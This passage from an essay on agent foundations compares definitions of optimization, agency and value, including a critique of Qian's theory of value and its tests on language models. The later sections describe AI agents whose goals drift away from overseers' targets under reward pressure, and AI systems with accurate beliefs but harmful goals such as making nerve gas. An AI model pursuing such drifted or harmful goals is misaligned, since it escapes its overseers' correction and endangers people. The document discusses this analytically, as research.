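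The two quantities average differently. The expected utility of a mixture of cases is the average over the cases, so it can't exceed the expected utility of the best case. The entropy of a mixture can exceed the entropy of every case in it. For example, a bit that is certainly 0 half the time and certainly 1 the other half has no entropy in either case but one bit of entropy overall, and a controller can remove that entropy only by finding out which case it is in. The theorem depends on this property of entropy, which expected utility lacks.

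*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) reintroduces goals in another way. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is based on how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function, with some allowance for mistakes. Suppose a system chooses the better of two options 89% of the time. Someone who doesn't know its goal needs 1 bit to record each choice, while someone who knows the goal and the rate of mistakes needs 0.50 bits on average, so knowing the goal saves 0.50 bits per choice. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change this saving, so the measure avoids the main defect of Wentworth's bits.

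MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for calculating the measure for a known utility function and for a class of candidate utility functions. But the measure scores how well a goal explains behaviour, not how much the behaviour achieves, so a system that reliably picks the larger of two crumbs can score as highly as one that reliably picks survival over extinction.

### Optimization and the six conditions

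Telephone engineers agreed on their task, but an optimizer's task depends on its goal. Holding a system steady comes closest to a common task, since autopilots, thermostats and chemical plants all need to do it and anyone can measure whether they succeed. It is also the task for which a limit exists. But steadiness is not the main concern of people who want to know whether a powerful AI system will do something terrible.

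Touchette and Lloyd could leave the goal out of their theory, as Shannon left out meaning. The omission matters more for control than for communication, because a controller can produce a predictable state that is the opposite of what its owner wanted. Yudkowsky leaves out only the strength of preferences and keeps their order, so someone has to rank the outcomes before counting bits.

Whether the condition on probabilities is met depends on which probabilities the measure needs. An engineer can estimate a sensor's error rate by testing it against known states, which is enough for the example with the fair bit. Yudkowsky's baseline requires the probabilities of outcomes in a world without the optimizer. For a chess program, one might estimate these by playing random legal moves in its place. For a company or a government, there is no agreed version of events without it, and no way to run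 that version many times and count the outcomes.

A limit applies to all designs, at least for a single action and for entropy. Under those conditions it is as general as Shannon's, since it covers systems of any kind and controllers that nobody has thought of. The vault example shows that such a general limit can reveal little about a particular system.

Some designs reach the limit for the fair bit, as does the controller that subtracts the right fraction of each reading, but no design reaches it for the biased bit. So unlike the limit in Shannon's theorem, the Touchette–Lloyd limit is achievable only in particular cases.

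The one advantage optimization has over communication in 1948 is that there are more working systems to study. Engineers can test a limit on control with an autopilot or a simulated flow, and researchers can record millions of choices made by AI models. But they still have to decide what to calculate from the records. For a system that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 89%, Yudkowsky's average is 0.89 bits, Garrabrant's score is 0.50, and Wentworth's depends on the scale of the utilities. No theorem about what such a system can or can't do yet gives a reason to prefer one of these numbers over the others.

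## Whether rival definitions of agency agree

Besides Shannon's theory, Altair cites as a precedent the search in the 1930s for a definition of an effective method, a calculation that a person can carry out by rule. Mathematicians proposed very different definitions that proved to cover the same calculations, which was good evidence that they described one thing. Definitions of agency haven't converged like that. They differ even on whether a thermostat is an agent, although a few theorems now connect them.

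### Three definitions that coincided

By 1936 logicians had three general definitions of an effective method. Doubling a number n shows how different they look:

| Definition | Main author | How to double n |
|---|---|---|
| General recursive functions | Kurt Gödel | Start from double(0) = 0 and add 2 for each step up to n |
| Lambda calculus | Alonzo Church | Treat n as the instruction "do this n times", and follow it twice |
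| Turing machines | Alan Turing | Move along a tape and write two new marks for every mark already there |

Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda calculus defines exactly the recursive functions, and Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions as the lambda calculus. Each proof translates between the two definitions. To turn a Turing machine into arithmetic, for example, one codes the whole tape as a single number and writes each step as a rule that produces the next number.

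An earlier definition of computability included only the primitive recursive functions, such as addition, multiplication and powers. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that grows faster than any of them. In a later, simpler version, its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. Everyone agreed that a person with enough paper could compute it by rule, so the definition was too narrow. The definitions that survived are also robust to changes in detail. For example, a Turing machine with more tapes or symbols may run faster, but it can't compute any additional functions.

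No theorem can prove that this shared class matches the intuitive idea, because that idea has no exact definition. Gödel was unconvinced when Church proposed the lambda calculus in 1934, and was persuaded only after reading Turing's analysis of a person calculating on paper. In her dialogue with Altair, Van Nostrand asks whether the agreement means that these definitions "are carving reality at some joint". Altair replies that a claim about a falling apple can be checked directly against reality, whereas the definition of an effective method is useful without existing in the world. If so, agreement between definitions matters more, because there is little else to check them against.

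### Purpose as feedback

Five years before Shannon's paper, three of his contemporaries tried to make purpose precise. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, looked only at an object's inputs and outputs and ignored how it was built. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. They reached their definition by narrowing the idea of behaviour in steps:

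1. Behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings.
2. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which rules out a thrown stone.
3. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" with some other object or event.
4. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the object keeps responding to its remaining distance from the goal and corrects its course.

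A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, but a clock isn't, because its movement, though orderly, heads for no final condition. A frog striking at a fly has a purpose but no feedback during the strike, which ends before its nerves could correct the movement. Some purposeful behaviour also involves prediction, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse will be.

The essay led to one definite conjecture, that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in voluntary movement. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely around its target, as a machine does when it overcorrects its errors. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless".

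Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that a motionless object with others moving around it changes relative to its surroundings, so by this definition it behaves. He also objected that the essay he was criticizing never explains "correlation", and that almost any two things are correlated in the ordinary sense of the word. For example, an alarm clock that runs down on a bedside table ends up in a definite relation to the bed. Taylor doubted that anybody could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

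Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything they had written. They held that purpose comes in degrees and depends partly on the observer's own objectives, as many useful scientific categories do. They also criticised him for not offering his own definition of purpose. Taylor then proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief that the behaviour will help satisfy it, though neither has to be conscious. This moved the difficulty to "desire" and "belief", which nobody could yet identify in a machine.

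Neither side could win this argument, because no calculation anyone wanted to make depended on the answer. Critics could have argued in the same way about whether entropy captures "information", but a telegraph engineer could use the coding theorems regardless of what they decided.

### What a regulator has to contain

Cybernetics, the field that grew out of such work, did produce theorems, including the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Suppose a room is exposed to eight kinds of weather, its heater has two settings, and under either setting each kind of weather produces a different temperature. Whatever rule the regulator follows, at least four kinds of weather must share a setting, so at least four temperatures remain possible. In bits, three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves at least two bits of variation in temperature.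 The entropy version of the law is the case of the Touchette–Lloyd limit in which no action can reduce entropy by itself. An engineer can use the law to work out how many settings a regulator needs, but not to test whether something is a regulator.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ashby, considers a regulator that sees the state of a system and responds. The state and the response together determine the outcome, and a good regulator makes that outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state. If a regulator sometimes heated a cold room and sometimes didn't, with different results, it could lower the entropy of the outcome by always choosing the response whose result was more common overall. Conant and Ashby called the rule that assigns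 a response to each state a model of the system.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and that policy could even be constant. For example, if keeping a valve shut leaves a building dry in all weathers, a valve rusted shut is a good regulator and therefore counts as a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's standard. In 2021 John Wentworth repaired the theorem by requiring the regulator to store what it has observed before it learns which of many tasks it will face. To do as well as possible at all of them, it must store everything that affects the probabilities of the system's states. The regulator therefore needs a model because it must prepare for many tasks rather than one.

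### Intelligence, adaptation and predictability

Modern definitions start from different ideas of what makes something an agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from success. They wanted a formal definition of machine intelligence that doesn't take humans as its standard, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they score a policy π by its average performance across all computable environments μ:

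Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V is the policy's expected total reward in an environment, between 0 and 1, and K is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment whose shortest program has ten digits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program has twenty digits has a weight of about one millionth.

The weights apply Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this use of the razor. The choice of weights matters because K depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that any computable policy, including a thermostat's, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the language is chosen to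 suit it. No one can calculate Υ exactly, either. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is computable only in the limit, so their practical test has to sample environments.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt how it chooses if its choices had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. Their test uses a causal diagram in which each variable has a rule for how it depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one rule at a time, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether the system's decision rule changes too.

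Their example is a mouse on ice choosing whether to go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this will go left instead. The same method separates ends from means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

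Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the aims behind them if every agent chooses optimally, agents learn of each change, and the experimenter can make all the changes needed. These are strong assumptions, but the result lets researchers investigate agency by experiment instead of arguing over what to call an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues start from prediction. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In bits, their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for a known utility function is

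MEG = max E[log₂ q(action | situation) − log₂(1/number of actions)]

The maximum is over policies q that are as random as possible for a given expected utility, from the worst possible to the best. The average E is over what the system actually does. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, one that always does scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0.

### Four devices and four verdicts

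A simple example shows where these definitions disagree. Each hour, a room is cold or warm with equal probability, and the right action is to heat it only when it is cold. A thermostat follows a sensor that misreads the room 11% of the time, so it acts correctly 89% of the time.

Universal intelligence requires more than one environment, so the last column of the table uses two equally weighted rooms. In the second room, the same switch runs a cooler, which reverses the right action. The learning thermostat has the same faulty sensor, but it tries both rules and keeps the one that makes the room more comfortable.

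| Device | Guided by feedback to the goal? | Adapts if the switch has a different effect? | MEG for comfort, in the heated room | Average success in both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Yes | No | 0.50 bits | 50% |
| Thermostat with reversed contacts | No | No | 0.50 bits | 50% |
| Heater stuck on | No | No | 0 bits | 50% |
| Thermostat that learns | Yes | Yes | 0.50 bits | 89% |

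An ordinary thermostat has a purpose under the 1943 definition, but it isn't an agent under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, because it would follow the same rule if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues use this example and add that the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, since the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. They say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error. The policy no longer adapts once training ends, so only the training process and the policy together count as an agent.

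MEG gives the thermostat with reversed contacts the same score as the working one, though the reversed one makes the room uncomfortable 89% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, because reliably defeating a goal is as unlikely to happen by accident as reliably achieving it. They mention that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

No change of scale would remove these disagreements. The ordinary and the learning thermostat have the same MEG score but different results on the causal test, so the MEG score doesn't determine the causal result. The causal result doesn't determine the MEG score either, because the ordinary thermostat and the stuck heater have the same causal result but different MEG scores.

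The disagreement is surprising because both definitions draw on Dennett and their authors overlap. MacDermott and colleagues explain part of it. The causal method needs someone to label which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. The same mouse counts as an agent if the diagram includes the rules as separate variables, but not if it omits them. MEG gives the same answer for both diagrams.

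But MEG also requires a choice of which variables to score. If one doesn't know the device's goal and allows any preference over temperatures, the stuck heater looks as if it pursues heat perfectly and scores 1 bit, twice as much as the working thermostat. Any deterministic system counts as maximally goal-directed if the chosen variables are its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide, and warn that a low score doesn't prove a lack of goals.

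MEG and the causal test disagree less if MEG also covers changes in the environment, an extension that MacDermott and colleagues leave for future work. Suppose we score each device over both rooms together and count the type of room as part of the situation. The ordinary thermostat is then right half of the time, and assuming that it wants comfort doesn't help to predict it, so its score falls to 0. The reversed thermostat's score also falls to 0, while the one that learns still scores 0.50 bits. The extended measure therefore picks out the same device as the causal test.

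That is the closest these definitions come to the agreement of the 1930s, but it depends on including the room with the cooler. The set of devices that count as agents changes with the list of rooms, whereas Turing's machines compute the same functions however many tapes they have. Universal intelligence would still give a different result from the other definitions for a device that learned to make every room uncomfortable. That device adapts and has a goal, but it would succeed only 11% of the time by the standard of comfort.

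Other definitions differ about what an agent must be able to do. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo ask whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem in which it sees only part of the situation. A machine with no outputs can pass this test, because its "actions" may exist only in the interpretation. By contrast, MEG is always zero for a system that can't affect the outcome.

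### What a capable agent must know

Theorems can connect definitions of agency that don't agree. For example, Richens and colleagues proved that a system competent at enough goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, so competence in their sense implies some knowledge of that environment.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions by a fixed rule. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

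An observer can extract the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a switch fails 11% of the time. The agent's goal is to press it 100 times and have it fail either at most r times or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. The agent can't influence the failure rate, so it does best by choosing the likelier outcome. A perfect agent bets on "more than r" when r is 10 or less, and on "at most r" when r is 11 or more. The observer sees the bet change at 11 and can estimate the failure rate at 11% without looking inside the agent.

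An imperfect agent may change its bet a little early or late, which blurs the estimate. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues bound the error by

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.11 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 4.7 percentage points for goals of depth 101 and 1.5 points for depth 1,001. Agents that can manage longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models, whatever their design. Rare events are an exception because an imperfect agent may know very little about them.

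The theorem does not apply to the thermostat. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it can choose the better action without knowing how much better it is. This supports the critics of the good regulator theorem, since a perfect regulator of this kind need not contain a model.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

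Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random and see only part of its environment. It also has to be competent at far fewer goals. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent that bets by tossing a coin between two exclusive alternatives wins half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing.

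These theorems go further than older results that fit beliefs and desires to behaviour. One can assign a utility function and beliefs even to a device that acts at random, but that doesn't show the device has learned anything. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, which shows that the agent's policy contains this information but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Proofs in the 1930s showed that rival definitions of computability were equivalent, whereas this theorem proves an implication in only one direction. Competence at many goals implies a model, but a weather simulator contains a model and pursues no goals. The theorem also takes the goals as given, so it leaves open what it is for a system to have a goal of its own.

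### New theories under the same name

Researchers continue to propose general theories of agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define agency by three criteria: the system acts on beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and an observer can trace those actions to its internal states. They measure degrees of agency by empowerment, Shannon's channel capacity with actions as the input and the observations the agent anticipates as the output. In a simulated maze, they show that an agent's empowerment can be zero, intermediate or high depending on its model of the world.

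Empowerment is a channel capacity, so Shannon's theorem gives it an exact meaning. If a heater does the opposite of its switch setting 11% of the time, the switch carries 0.50 bits per use. But capacity is a maximum over all the ways of using a switch, so it doesn't depend on how the system uses it. A device that set a reliable switch by tossing a coin would have one bit of empowerment and a MEG of zero. Empowerment therefore measures how much a system could do, which may matter to anyone worried about its power, but not whether it is trying to do anything.

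Another 2026 proposal, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, echoes Shannon's title. Its central quantity is bi-predictability, the share of the total uncertainty in a loop of observations, actions and outcomes that becomes shared predictability. It defines agency as the capacity to choose actions that affect outcomes. Intelligence also requires noticing when the interaction is getting worse and adapting. By these definitions, the ordinary thermostat could be an agent, but only something like the learning thermostat could be intelligent. The theory sets a ceiling on bi-predictability for passive systems, and choosing actions lowers the value below that ceiling. Noise also lowers it, so a low value is not enough to identify an agent.

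Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, use "agency" in yet another sense. Their agents predict a stream of observations and, for now, take no actions. That may be a sensible simplification for studying how a system interprets what it sees, but a system that only observes can't meet the definition in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. The theorems of the 1930s ruled out this kind of divergence between definitions of computation.

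### Is disagreement normal before a breakthrough?

A defender of agent foundations can answer that definitions disagree in every field before somebody finds the right one. A survey of definitions of computation in 1930 would also have looked discouraging. Primitive recursion proved too narrow, and Gödel rejected Church's later proposal. As late as 1953, Robert Fano could list four incompatible fields that went by the name of information theory.

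I think this reply is right that disagreement doesn't show that agency has no good definition. It gives less reason for optimism, because the logicians could test their definitions against cases they agreed on. Ackermann's function counted against primitive recursion because everybody accepted that it could be calculated. People who define agency don't agree about the thermostat, so each can accept what a favourite definition implies about it and reject the others. The logicians also took far less time. Church made his proposal to Gödel in 1934 and Turing published his equivalence proof in 1937, while more than 80 years have passed since Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purpose.

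Rival definitions of agency may instead never agree because they measure different things, as happened with information. Fisher's and Shannon's measures rank noisy lines in opposite orders, and statisticians and engineers each kept the one that suited their task. "Agency" may likewise divide into competence, adaptation and the pursuit of a goal. Researchers would then need theorems about each, and could stop looking for one definition that includes them all.

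Competence has come furthest in meeting the six conditions. Richens and colleagues have a definite task, reaching specified states, and anyone can check whether an agent succeeds. For this purpose they can ignore how the agent is built and whether it has wishes of its own. The probabilities can be measured in a small artificial world, but not yet in the open world where people deploy AI systems. Their theorem sets a limit on all designs, since no architecture can reliably reach distant goals without the information in a world model.

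It is less clear whether any design attains that limit. An agent with a perfect model and unlimited time to plan would choose the best policy for every goal, so a good enough model is sufficient as well as necessary. But nobody has shown how inaccurate a model can be before a given level of success becomes impossible, so there is not yet a single number, like channel capacity, at which the necessary and sufficient conditions coincide.

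Adaptation and goal-directedness meet fewer of the conditions. *Discovering Agents* has a correctness theorem and MEG has an algorithm, but neither establishes a limit on what a system with a given score can do. Users of a language model could not infer from a score of 0.50 bits, for example, which outcomes the model is unable to bring about. MEG also requires running different policies in the system's environment, which is easy in a simulation and may be impossible for a company or a government. Working systems are plentiful, and a language model that changes its plan when someone describes a different world to it is already a better test case than a thermostat.

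## Whether values can be measured without their content

The theorems about competent agents take the agent's goals as given. Entropy can be calculated without knowing what a message means, which suggests looking for a measure of value that applies regardless of what someone values. Economists had a candidate a year before Shannon published his theory.

### A number for preferences

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximizing the average of a number, which they called utility. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. In plain words, its four axioms are:

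1. Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
2. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. If B lies between A and C in the person's preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the rest of the gamble is the same.

Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and we assign tea a utility of 1 and milk a utility of 0. If they are indifferent between a certain coffee and a gamble with an 89% chance of tea and an 11% chance of milk, coffee has a utility of 0.89. The theorem then predicts other choices. For example, an even chance of coffee or milk has an expected utility of 0.445, so the person should prefer a 45% chance of tea with milk otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.45.

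The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the numbers can't show whether tea matters more to Ann than to Ben. The axioms also don't restrict what people want, so somebody who prefers a war to a cup of tea can satisfy all four. The theorem doesn't show that a person contains a utility function either. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who uses "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the belief that people choose something because its utility is higher. Economists assign the utility after they observe the choice.

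Utility has nevertheless been very fruitful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises its use in AI but grants that it is the foundation of modern economics. Unlike entropy, though, utility has no coding theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to describe consistent choices, but not how well any chooser could do.

### What a tip is worth to a gambler

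In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) found a limit of that kind by setting utility aside. Shannon's coding theorem had given the transmission rate a meaning only for systems that use codes. Some engineers were designing radar detectors to maximize the rate anyway, which Kelly considered unjustified without further analysis. One could use utility to rate how bad each kind of error is, but he thought that approach "too general to shed any light on the specific problems of communication theory".

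John Kelly considered a gambler who learns results over a private wire before they become public and can still bet at the original odds. Suppose the bets are on a fair coin at even odds, and the tips are wrong 11% of the time. Betting everything on every toss gives the highest average winnings, multiplying the expected capital by 1.78 each time. But the gambler still has money after 100 tosses only if all 100 tips were right, and the chance of that is about one in 115,000.

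Suppose instead that the gambler always bets a share f of the capital. Each win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many tosses, the number of doublings per toss approaches

G = 0.89 log₂(1 + f) + 0.11 log₂(1 − f).

The growth rate is greatest when 0.89/(1 + f) = 0.11/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.78. It is then 0.89 log₂ 1.78 + 0.11 log₂ 0.22 = 0.50, so the capital doubles about every two tosses. Without the tip, the best possible growth rate is zero. The tip therefore adds 0.50 bits per bet, which equals its mutual information with the coin.

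A gambler who misjudges the tip bets the wrong share and grows more slowly:

| Error rate the gambler assumes | Share of capital bet | Growth (bits per bet) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 11% (correct) | 78% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | −0.10 |
| 0% | 100% | Certain ruin |

The same argument works for any number of outcomes. Let outcome x have probability p(x), and let a winning dollar return 1/p(x) dollars, which makes the odds fair. After receiving tip y, the gambler divides the whole capital among the outcomes, putting a share b(x|y) on each. (Spreading money over every outcome has the same effect as holding some back.) The capital is then multiplied by b(x|y)/p(x), so the average growth is

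G = Σ p(x,y) log₂( b(x|y)/p(x) ).

The best choice is to bet in proportion to one's beliefs, b(x|y) = p(x|y), because any other choice lowers G by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and b. With this choice, G = I(X;Y).

If the odds aren't fair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the tip still adds exactly I(X;Y) to the growth rate. A cut can reduce that gain. Suppose a winning $1 bet returns only $1.10. Betting on the tip then returns an average of 0.89 × $1.10 = $0.98 per dollar, so the gambler should not bet, and the tip's 0.50 bits of information add nothing to the growth rate. Barron and Cover later proved that in any market, side information raises the growth rate by at most its mutual information with the outcome, a result cited in *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998).

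The logarithm in Kelly's result comes from reinvestment, because gains that multiply have logarithms that add, and not from how much the gambler enjoys money. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar every week. A tip that is wrong 11% of the time then earns him 78 cents a week on average, and one that is wrong 1% of the time earns 98 cents. The second tip carries 84% more information but earns only 26% more.

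Kelly therefore measured one kind of value without its content. The growth rate is the same whether the gambler wants to endow a hospital or buy a yacht, because money can pay for either. Similarly, the telephone company could ignore what messages meant because its subscribers understood them. Kelly's simplification limits his result to things that people can accumulate and reinvest.

### From money to any goal

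Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, tries to extend Kelly's result to goals in general, and presents this as Shannon's method applied to value. Qian discards morality, market price and psychology, and defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress towards its goal. The resource may be energy, computing time or money. If the agent spends an amount e on each of several activities, and k is the weight of that activity in its goal, then

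V = Σ k ln e.

Three axioms lead to this formula. Each extra unit of resource must help less than the last, the values of independent activities must add up, and changing the unit of the resource must change every plan's value by the same constant. The best plan divides the resource in proportion to the weights. An agent with 100 hours and weights of 0.89 and 0.11 should therefore spend 89 hours on the first activity and 11 on the second. Splitting the time evenly would lower the plan's value by 0.35 on Qian's scale, which is 0.50 bits.

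The axioms are stronger than they look, because they give a value of minus infinity to any plan that spends nothing on an activity with a weight of 0.01, however well it does everything else. Qian excludes goals with thresholds, such as building a bridge that is useless until it reaches the other side, and goals that an agent can fully satisfy. Qian also concedes that a different axiom about units would have given a linear formula by the same argument. The third version of *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) presented Kelly's compounding as a separate route to the logarithm that shared no premises with the axioms. In a later version, Qian admits that the axiom about units is compounding in another form, but the appendix still contains the earlier claim.

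Qian acknowledges that the bound on gains is Kelly's, with "wealth" replaced by any resource that an agent's successes replenish. Perceiving the world through a channel can add at most I(X;Y) to an agent's growth rate. The loss from wrong beliefs, which Qian calls dissipation, is the one in the betting table. If a gambler wrongly assumes a 1% error rate, their wealth grows at 0.26 bits per bet instead of 0.50, a loss of 0.24.

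### The tests on language models

In the initial test, four small language models chose among seven actions on 100 tasks with known answers. Qian treated each model's choice as a tip about the correct action. From some of the tasks Qian estimated how often each choice was right, then calculated how fast a gambler who knew those rates would have grown richer on the rest. In bits, the results were:

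| Model size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Information about the correct action | Growth on new tasks | Growth if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | 1.84 | 1.32 | −4.70 |
| 3 | 87% | 2.25 | 1.79 | −1.25 |
| 8 | 86% | 2.18 | 1.60 | −2.39 |
| 7 | 96% | 2.57 | 2.05 | 1.05 |

Information correlated with accuracy rather than size. Qian then fixed the predictions in advance and tested ten models from five families on three kinds of classification. The rank correlation between information and accuracy was 0.977, and each extra bit of information came with 0.935 bits of extra growth on new questions. Adding tasks in mathematics, step-by-step computation and programming gave a similar slope of 0.953. Eleven of the twelve checks on this extension passed. In the one that failed, the programming models were too similar in accuracy to rank reliably.

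These numbers are less impressive than they sound. No model in these tests owned a resource or pursued a goal, and Qian only calculated the results of betting. If a model makes the same kinds of mistakes on old and new questions, Kelly's theorem guarantees that the calculated growth will be close to the mutual information. A slope near one therefore shows that the models' mistakes were stable. Qian acknowledges that growth and information are equal by definition on the questions used for the estimates.

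### What goes beyond Kelly

The most ambitious new claim in the early versions was that the growth rates of many agents in the same world can't add up to more than the world's entropy. An outside reviewer found a counterexample. If two gamblers both know the result of every fair coin toss and bet their own money against a bookmaker, each doubles their capital every time. Their growth rates add up to 2 bits, but the coin has an entropy of only 1 bit. The fifth version withdrew the claim and applies the limit only to agents that pool their money and information, which makes them a single agent for whom Kelly's result already holds. The corrected paper still contains a sentence reporting that the test results stayed within the old limit.

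Qian also argues that agents whose values are not comparable can agree on a price for the resource. An agent's price is its total goal weight divided by its budget, and agents are supposed to trade until their prices match. But doubling all of an agent's weights doubles its price without changing how it divides its resources. Comparing two agents' prices therefore requires a common scale for their values, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't provide.

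A later experiment gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 something to bet in shared pools. Qian had published the pass/fail rule beforehand, in a request for up to $1,500 on the funding site Manifund, and promised to publish the result either way. The difference between two agents' growth rates matched the difference in their information to within 0.07 bits. In another part of the test, the agents worked out how to combine two signals that were worthless separately but revealed the outcome together.

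Qian presents these as predictions that no earlier theory makes on its own. But the prediction about growth rates follows from Kelly's formula in one step. Two gamblers in the same pool face the same odds, so subtracting one growth rate from the other cancels the odds and leaves only the difference in information. Claude bet much as Kelly recommends, and the experiment is better evidence of that than of a new law of value.

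The remaining prediction was about goals that change. In Qian's model, overseers keep correcting a population of agents towards a target goal, while agents whose goals pay better gain resources and influence. The population's average goal settles at a distance from the target of

(spread of goals × pull of the rewards) / strength of correction.

Doubling the strength of correction halves the distance from the target, but removing the reward for the wrong goals eliminates that distance. Qian concludes that designers should fix incentives before they add more oversight. This is the part most relevant to AI safety, but its mathematics comes from standard control theory and an equation from evolutionary biology, not from Kelly. Earlier tests on small models were inconclusive, and in all 72 runs with Claude the agents' goals became too similar for the formula to apply. Qian now claims the formula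 only as a mathematical result. Near the point where one goal took over from another, reducing the reward for the wrong goal brought every run to the target while stronger correction had no effect, but Qian had not predicted this.

### Accurate beliefs and terrible goals

Suppose two AI systems receive the tip that is wrong 11% of the time and bet equally well. One spends its winnings on vaccines and the other on nerve gas. Both grow at 0.50 bits per bet and neither has any dissipation. Qian identifies misalignment with dissipation, so by that measure both systems are perfectly aligned. The main objection to a theory of value without content is that it leaves out what matters most, because whether an AI system is safe depends heavily on which goals it has. Qian's own account of changing goals supports the objection. Beliefs can be checked against the world, but Qian holds that the world contains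 no fact about what an agent ought to value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar objection to utility. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as kindness, which a record of choices leaves out. For example, two people might both visit a sick aunt instead of going to a concert, one out of loyalty and the other in hope of an inheritance. A defender of utility can answer that their preferences do differ once the outcomes are described in enough detail, because only the loyal one would still visit after the aunt had changed her will. That is a good answer, but most of the difficulty then lies in describing the outcomes, and the utility theorem doesn't help with that.

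Choices may not even reveal which outcomes a person favours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that preferring simple explanations of behaviour isn't enough to distinguish a person who pursues a goal imperfectly from one who reliably acts against their own interests.

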